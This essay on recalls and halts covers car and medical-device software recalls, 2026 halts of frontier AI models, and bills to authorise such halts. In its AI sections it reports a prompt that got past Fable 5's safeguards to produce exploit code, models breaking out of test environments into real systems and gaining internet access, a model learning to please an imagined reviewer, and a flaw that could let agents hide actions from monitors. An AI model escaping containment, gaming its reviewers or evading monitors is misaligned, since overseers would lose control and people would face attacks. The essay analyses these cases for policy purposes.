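The coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed relies on AI developers to disclose failed tests, so it could run into the farmers' problem. Suppose a developer finds a possible fault in a model it is selling. If it reports the fault, a regulator halts the model, which costs the developer $100 million. If it says nothing, there is a one-in-five chance of an accident that would cost it $300 million in damages and lost customers. Silence costs it $60 million on average, so it stays silent. If the accident would also do $1 billion of uncompensated harm to other people, the developer's silence costs them $200 million on average.

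If the government pays half the cost of a halt, reporting costs the developer only $50 million, so it reports. The public pays $50 million to avoid an expected $200 million of harm.

But the payment also affects what the developer does before release. Suppose $11 million of extra testing would cut the chance of such a fault from 30% to 10%. The table shows the average total cost to the developer in each case, assuming that if a fault appears, the developer either stays silent or reports it, whichever is cheaper.

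| Indemnity | With extra testing | Without it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17 million | $18 million | Tests, but hides any fault |
| Half the cost of a halt | $16 million | $15 million | Skips the testing, but reports any fault |
| Half, but only for developers that did the testing | $16 million | $18 million | Tests, and reports any fault |

Conditional payment works best here, and it resembles what the Department of Agriculture now does. But a developer that skipped the testing is the most likely to have faults, and it will still hide them because it can't claim the indemnity. The regulator must also be able to check that the testing was real.

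A heavy penalty for concealment could achieve the same result without public money. If an accident after a cover-up cost the developer more than $500 million, silence would cost more than $100 million on average, and reporting would be cheaper even with no indemnity. The developer would also have good reason to do the testing. But this works only if investigators can prove that the developer knew about the fault, and if the developer has $500 million to lose. Many poultry farmers and AI start-ups would go bankrupt before paying that much, so increasing the fine beyond what they could pay would not deter them further.

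## Recalling software already in use in cars and medical devices

American car makers must fix safety defects at their own expense, whereas poultry farmers are compensated for destroyed flocks. Software defects can be fixed quickly. Tesla updated about 1.8 million cars over the internet within four months of a recall in December 2023. But officials soon opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, and in 2026 they opened a similar one into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

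### Removing, disabling and correcting

A maker can carry out a recall by taking the product back, disabling the faulty function or correcting the fault. To take a product back, the maker has to find every copy, persuade the owners to give them up and usually supply replacements.

Disabling a function is often the quickest remedy, because the maker doesn't need to know how to fix the fault. The maker needs only a way to switch the function off and a product that is still useful without it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed but kept driving. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles that day, using weather controls and altered maps to keep them off fast roads likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

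Correcting a fault usually takes longer than halting use, because engineers must understand the fault, write and test new software, and install it on every car or device. Waymo owns all its vehicles and knows which software each one runs, so it can install a correction without asking anyone. Tesla can still send updates to cars its customers own.

Many other cars need a mechanic to install the fix. AutoSoftToday's *April 2026 Automotive Recall Summary* counted 14 American software recalls that month, covering 2.1 million vehicles. Makers could fix only two of these remotely, and those two covered 34,525 vehicles. Ford recalled 1.39 million older F-150 pickups that can suddenly shift down into second gear. FleetOwner's *Recall Roundup* reported that Ford planned to send warning letters on 27 April but did not expect the final remedy until July. That remedy is new software that dealers must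 install.

### Recalls without orders

A car maker that finds a safety defect must tell its customers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA can also investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, but it almost never orders one. Makers began 997 recalls in 2025, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. They began 88% of these without NHTSA's involvement and the rest after an investigation, and NHTSA ordered none of them.

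Manufacturers probably recall products voluntarily because delay can bring fines and lawsuits. Voluntary recalls also help NHTSA, since a contested order can take years. In one dispute over air bag inflators, the agency published a supplement to its initial decision in 2024 and had still not finished the case in the spring of 2026.

On 29 April 2026 NHTSA used its strongest power, a recall order, for the first time in decades. The order covered replacement air bag inflators made by the Chinese company DTN. Twelve of them had burst in American cars, killing ten people and severely injuring two, according to NHTSA (2026). The agency issued the order only 27 days after its initial decision. But DTN denied that its inflators were in American cars, unknown importers had probably brought them in illegally, and nobody had a list of the cars that contained them. NHTSA acknowledged that a traditional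 recall was unlikely.

### Tesla's Autopilot update

Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after several Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, after two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla reported that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse, and recalled 2,031,220 cars.

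The update made warnings more prominent on some models and checked more strictly that drivers were paying attention. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting that made a nudge of the wheel switch off both the automatic steering and the cruise control. Without it, a nudge switched off only the steering, and some drivers did not notice while the cruise control kept the car moving.

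In April 2024 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), listed 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path, in six it lost control on a slippery road, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. When NHTSA's testers obscured the camera, they found no difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings. The new setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on and off even while the car was moving.

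The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the update failed, because well over a million cars had it and nobody outside Tesla knew how far those cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage. The optional setting is a more serious problem, because the fault remains in every car whose driver leaves the setting off.

Tesla expected to start sending the update on or shortly after the day it filed the recall, according to its page *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*. By then the investigation had lasted more than two years. Remote updating sped up the repair but not the decision to make it.

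### What Cruise withheld

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and didn't mention the dragging. The DMV said the video they played ended when the taxi first stopped, but Cruise insisted it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody told the officials what they had missed. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

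On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service. It said that the cars endangered the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 vehicles to change how the software behaved after a collision. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

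Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, citing cost and competition. Cruise had fixed its software in about a month. Like the owner of Three Mile Island, the company found it much harder to regain the trust of officials who relied on it for their evidence.

### Waymo's recurring faults

A software update that Waymo widely installed in mid-September 2025 caused its taxis' trouble with school buses. The update changed how the taxis predicted the movements of other road users. Waymo had designed the taxis not to hold up buses. After the update, the software sometimes classed a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

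All 3,067 vehicles had the fault. Waymo identified it in October and finished updating the fleet on 17 November, 56 days after the first known incident. Returning to the previous software version, as most airlines did with the A320 that month, might have been faster. When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, every vehicle had already been updated. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

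The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses, one of them while a student was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had issued updates to fix the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving and leaving, but the company declined because it thought its fixes were sufficient. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, is examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026.

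NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo's software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have made incidents much rarer. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks, so if NHTSA counted incidents over many months afterwards, most could fall after the fix even at a much lower rate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But either the fix was incomplete or a different fault was causing the same behaviour.

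Waymo's problems on freeways also returned. In April 2026 six of its taxis drove into construction zones in Phoenix, and in May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. The company restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that Waymo updated 3,871 vehicles between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

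Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Within a week, Waymo had taken them off freeways everywhere else too, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

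Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo still had no remedy for that problem. The other concerned taxis that responded wrongly to police directing traffic, a fault Waymo had finished correcting on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

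| Recall | Vehicles | Speed of the response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, conduct after a crash, 2023 | 950 | Driverless fleet idle 24 days after the crash | Driverless service never restarted |
| Tesla, Autopilot misuse, 2023 | 2,031,220 | 90% corrected within four months | 20 crashes in updated cars by May 2024 |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | Corrected 56 days after the first known incident | Most incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix |
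| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | 3,791 | Restricted the same day | Permanent fix still to come in May |
| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | 3,871 | Corrected 42 days after the May incidents | Eleven closed-lane incidents that autumn |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | 4,488 | Off all freeways about a week after the last incidents | No remedy by late November |

Waymo has a reasonable argument against idling its whole fleet. It told Axios that its taxis have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is even roughly right, a full halt could cause injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. The freeway ban avoids most of this risk because the taxis can still use other roads.

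### Pacemakers and infusion pumps

The FDA sorts medical device recalls into three classes by how dangerous the fault is. Class I covers faults with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers faults that are unlikely to hurt anyone. Patients may be able to keep the device under a recall of any class, because the FDA also counts correcting a device as a recall.

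In August 2017 the FDA approved new firmware, the software built into a device, for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States. A security flaw could have let someone nearby drain the battery or change the pacing of the patient's heart, although no such attack had been reported. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode.

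Abbott's experience with earlier updates suggested that 0.003% of the pacemakers (about 14, if every patient had the update) would stop working completely and 0.023% (about 107) would lose their settings. An immediate compulsory update could therefore have done more harm than the flaw. The FDA and Abbott asked doctors to discuss the update with each patient, and advised against replacing the devices because that would have required surgery.

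Sometimes a product has to be removed from use, but removing it quickly would be dangerous. In 2010 the FDA ordered Baxter to recall and destroy as many as 200,000 Colleague infusion pumps, which feed drugs and fluids into the bloodstream, after years of failed corrections. Hospitals could not have replaced them all at once, so the FDA gave them until July 2012 to switch, and patients continued to depend on the recalled pumps in the meantime.

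### Early recalls of medical AI

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance. That is roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route, which doesn't require companies to test a device on patients first. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

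Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for factors such as the type of company. Poor testing is a plausible explanation, but the study can't prove it. Devices made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, perhaps partly because large companies sell more units and so discover more faults. The 43% figure can also mislead, because it counts a device again each time it is recalled. Only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

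The true number of corrections is probably higher, since Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

### A channel to every copy

The speed of a software recall depends on whether the maker can update every copy remotely. Tesla, using remote updates, had corrected 90% of its recalled cars by the first quarter of 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA estimated in 2015 that about a quarter of vehicles are never repaired in ordinary recalls, where owners must take the car to a dealer. Age explains some of this difference, because Teslas are newer than most cars and owners of old cars are less likely to respond to a recall, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

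The maker of an AI model that people have downloaded has no such channel for sending fixes. A channel can also spread faults, as Waymo's did in September 2025, or give attackers a way in, as the pacemakers' wireless connection might have. It is also of no use until the maker has a fix to send. NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) has a long list of recalls, many of them by Ford, that still had no remedy after more than 60 days.

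### Whether software recalls are too easy

A remote update costs the maker little and hardly inconveniences the customer, so a recall can become a formality. NHTSA doesn't have to approve a fix before the maker installs it and reports the defect as corrected. Tesla's optional setting and Waymo's return to freeways both support this criticism. A maker that has to pay for a million dealer visits has a stronger reason to get the repair right the first time, though dealer repairs can also fail.

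Requiring independent proof before any update could make matters worse, because the faulty software would keep running during testing. Regulators could instead let the maker install the update immediately but keep the affected function switched off until an independent tester had checked the update. California's freeway ban is somewhat similar because it stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action is effective, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

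The school bus fault gives an idea of how long such proof might take. Police issued the 12 citations over about seven weeks, when Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by NHTSA's estimate, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, the fleet would have had only a 5% chance of driving 3.6 million miles without another citation, so about two weeks without one would have shown that the update had done some good. To show in the same way that the update had cut the rate by 90%, the fleet would have needed 36 million miles without a citation, or about 18 weeks of driving.

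Tests with a school bus on a closed course would be quicker. But Waymo validated its update before installing it, and its taxis kept passing school buses, so regulators would also need evidence from public roads. Waymo could have collected that evidence by putting a safety driver, ready to brake, in each taxi near schools.

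## The first halts of frontier AI in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their main models, so either company can switch off a model for everyone at once. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic do this with two models the company had released three days earlier. Over the following months both companies also stopped parts of their own training.

| Halt | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | How long | Conditions for restarting |
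|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards | US Commerce Department | All use of both models | 18 days, or 14 for some American users of Mythos 5 | None published |
| OpenAI, August | A break-in by its models, and signs that a new model was dangerous | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | New safeguards, as judged by OpenAI |
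| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by its models during security tests | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments and some security tests | Several weeks for most of the training | New monitoring, as judged by Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | A model that gained internet access | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Additional safeguards, as judged by OpenAI |

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

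On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Fable 5 was for the public. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that could help with a cyberattack.

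On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. A narrower halt was probably possible, because two weeks later the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. But Anthropic would have needed some notice to arrange it.

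The trigger was a report from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software weaknesses and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House.

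Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners very little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. It adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after Anthropic changed them.

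The government did not publish its reasons, but there is a decent case for the order. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users, and on 12 June officials learned that somebody had got past them. They could not yet have known how much of that ability the method exposed. Stopping both models for a few days while they found out was defensible. An 18-day halt is harder to justify, because running the same prompts on weaker models should not take that long.

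### The secret order

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* infers from press reports that the order most likely rested on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but an order covering all foreigners worldwide had no precedent.

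Roosevelt also stretched an existing statute to close the banks in 1933, but he did it in public. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that government agencies usually face. If the order was based on that act, Anthropic could not easily have sued as Hornbeck did over the drilling moratorium.

Critics objected that the order was secret, applied no published standard and singled out one company. The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some people suspected that the government was punishing it. The evidence for this is circumstantial. There is an innocent explanation for acting against Anthropic first, since Amazon's report was only about Fable 5. But the government never explained why it left other models alone if they could do the same things. A published standard would have let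 outsiders check whether the government was treating companies alike.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration was also making it easier to sell advanced chips to China. Allied governments had lost access too, and many had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week earlier, the president had told American security agencies in a memorandum to make sure that no company could switch off AI systems their staff depended on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight".

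Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the order. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for compulsory testing of powerful models by qualified outsiders. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited heavy regulation but thought the order dangerously political. LeCun has a point that warnings make governments nervous, but Amodei proposed testing that would apply to every developer, while the order was a private letter to one of them.

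### How access came back

The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A new classifier seems to have satisfied officials. Anthropic trained it in consultation with them, and it blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, so part of the burden of ending the halt fell on customers who had done nothing wrong.

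Anthropic thanked users for their patience but did not mention refunds in its announcement. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that had to pay for it with credits. Most subscribers probably lost little, because the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. But the organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their systems had no equal substitute. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access for partners abroad.

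Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to test new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. It began drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Severity in the draft depends on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method helps with, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily other people could find the method.

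Anthropic says the method Amazon found would score low on the first two. Officials could have used such a scale on 12 June, when they had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one. But the companies drafting the scale make the products it could be used to halt, and Anthropic itself argued that binding regulation should apply such rules equally to every frontier developer.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

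OpenAI began halting its own work in July, after its models broke into Hugging Face. It stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately and let each resume when it was secure enough, much as the Treasury had cleared banks to reopen one by one in 1933.

On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. This level comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy first published in 2023. The framework committed OpenAI to pause development at that level and work out further protections, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay,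 a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had prepared a halt in advance, and it worked to the extent that a threshold written three years earlier slowed a valuable product. But OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had reached the threshold, and it could change the policy at any time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the policy that August.

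OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tried smaller ones. Much of the work on Astra also waited until staff could move it to better-protected computers, and they moved safety research first. Customers could still use the models already on sale.

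OpenAI also introduced a rule for halting individual tasks. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the task.

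As with a stock market circuit breaker, uncertainty leads to a halt, but the process is less automatic. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described an automatic pause, but in OpenAI's own account people have to stop the task. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a model could keep working for an hour before anyone stopped it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. That is expensive, but it lets the company stop one dangerous task without stopping everything else.

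### Anthropic's answer

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. In February, the company had weakened its 2023 promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that the company had stopped some training because its models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. In three cases, this happened because an outside tester's system was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where unreleased models practise tasks. It also paused outside security tests of those models and, briefly,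 its own tests. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed with a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape, but some environments still needed a manual review.

A halt to certain kinds of training was probably already under way when Anthropic said it didn't need a pause. Its statement was compatible with that halt because it was about halting whole models. But outsiders learned of the partial halt only when most of it was over.

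Anthropic had also halted work before the summer's incidents. In February it noticed that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was learning to please an imagined reviewer instead of doing its tasks properly. Anthropic discarded three days of work and restarted from one of the earlier copies that developers save during training, as airlines went back to older software on the A320. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and returned each faulty one to use only after repairing it. Also in April, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job.

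Precise exit criteria are useful only if someone has identified the right dangers, and this work had a large gap. Anthropic had not properly monitored tests run by outsiders, where the models later broke into real systems. Its reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms.

Anthropic called for the whole industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down together as soon as possible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, also wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could check. He told Nolan that the companies' decisions so far had been "ad hoc".

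### A second pause in September

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Hours later it announced that it had paused training its latest models, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access that month. The second explanation fits better with OpenAI's next steps, barring internet access and strengthening the barriers around its models.

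OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. To test the new barriers, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems and resumed training on 1 October.

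It did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not have known that the halt was over. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. By contrast, the FAA tested Boeing's repairs before it let the 737 MAX carry passengers again.

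Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to appear careful and to avoid falling behind. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI's August pause was a real effort, and that more of its researchers would have left without it. He expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models behave as intended. OpenAI released a version of Astra in November.

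The government showed little interest in extending the halts. President Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. According to Digg's summary of the report, the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with the NSA. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

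The request had no reported end date or exit criteria. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. These steps gave the NSA some of the secrecy it wanted and left the companies free to continue.

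With only two companies involved, a voluntary halt could work quickly, as the biologists' moratorium did in 1974. But the biologists had asked each other to stop, whereas this request came from an agency that both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. An undisclosed weakness could help the agency break codes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause would protect them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because others would probably make the same discoveries. A pause would also leave the weaknesses in place, and engineers need time to replace a faulty code.

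### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, three weeks after the government lifted the order against Anthropic. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

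1. The Secretary may issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. This order expires after 45 days.
2. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
3. Every order must state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.
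4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. It can then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

Congress would receive a copy of every order. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed auditors, who would be required to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day for each violation, and PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

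These rules would have addressed most of the complaints about the June order, because Anthropic would have known what it had to do and could have made the government defend its evidence. But the time limits are generous to the government. A provisional order followed by a final one could stop a model for 135 days on a single written finding, more than seven times as long as the Fable 5 suspension.

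The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less careful in defining the trigger than in setting out the procedure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The act calls such a risk imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but does not require the disaster to be close. A cautious Secretary could halt many models under that reading, although a court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

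Amazon's report probably would not have met this standard, because finding software flaws that weaker models can also find falls far short of causing $1 billion of damage. Anthropic might still have had trouble citing those weaker models in its defence, because the bill excludes harmful information that is publicly accessible elsewhere only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model.

Section 8 would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another halt like June's, since a future Secretary could cite a different national security reason and use export controls again. Section 8 would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the orders. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep.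 Lieu, that bill's switch would also have to let a company suspend risky accounts without stopping the whole model. A halt needs both a lawful order and a working switch, so there is a good case for combining the two bills.

Neither is law. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to revise the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

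### The European Union's power over its market

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in the EU, according to The Next Web. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the act also covers withdrawing or recalling a model, so the Commission can act against one already in use.

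Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. It had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, after their agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. But some lawyers argue that the act exempts research, including this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could take a finished model off the European market, but it could not have stopped the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

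## How AI differs from the halted industries

Sceptics give several reasons why nobody could halt AI the way regulators ground aircraft. Developers compete across borders, and their product is information, which people can hide and copy but can't take back once it spreads. There is no agreed way to measure the danger, and progress delayed by a pause might come quickly afterwards. Each of these problems also arose in at least one earlier halt.

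### Competition between developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to stop. Getting ahead of a rival that has stopped is worth $60 billion, and falling behind costs $60 billion. The chance of a disaster that hurts both developers is 10% if only one continues and 15% if both do. The table shows A's average gain or loss in billions of dollars. B faces the same choice.

| What they do | If a disaster would cost A $400 billion | If a disaster would cost A $800 billion |
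|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| Only A stops | −100 | −140 |
| Only B stops | +20 | −20 |
| Both continue | −60 | −120 |

If a disaster would cost company A $400 billion, A does better by continuing whether or not company B stops. B reasons the same way, so both continue, and each ends up $60 billion worse off than if both had stopped. Promising to stop doesn't help unless the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than the $20 billion either company would gain by breaking it.

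If a disaster would cost $800 billion, A prefers to do whatever B does. With these numbers, A should stop if it thinks B is more likely than not to stop. Good verification might then be enough without any penalty. If a disaster would cost more than $1,200 billion, A should stop even if B doesn't. But a company counts only its own losses, and it can't lose more than it has, so it may continue when the public would be much better off if it stopped.

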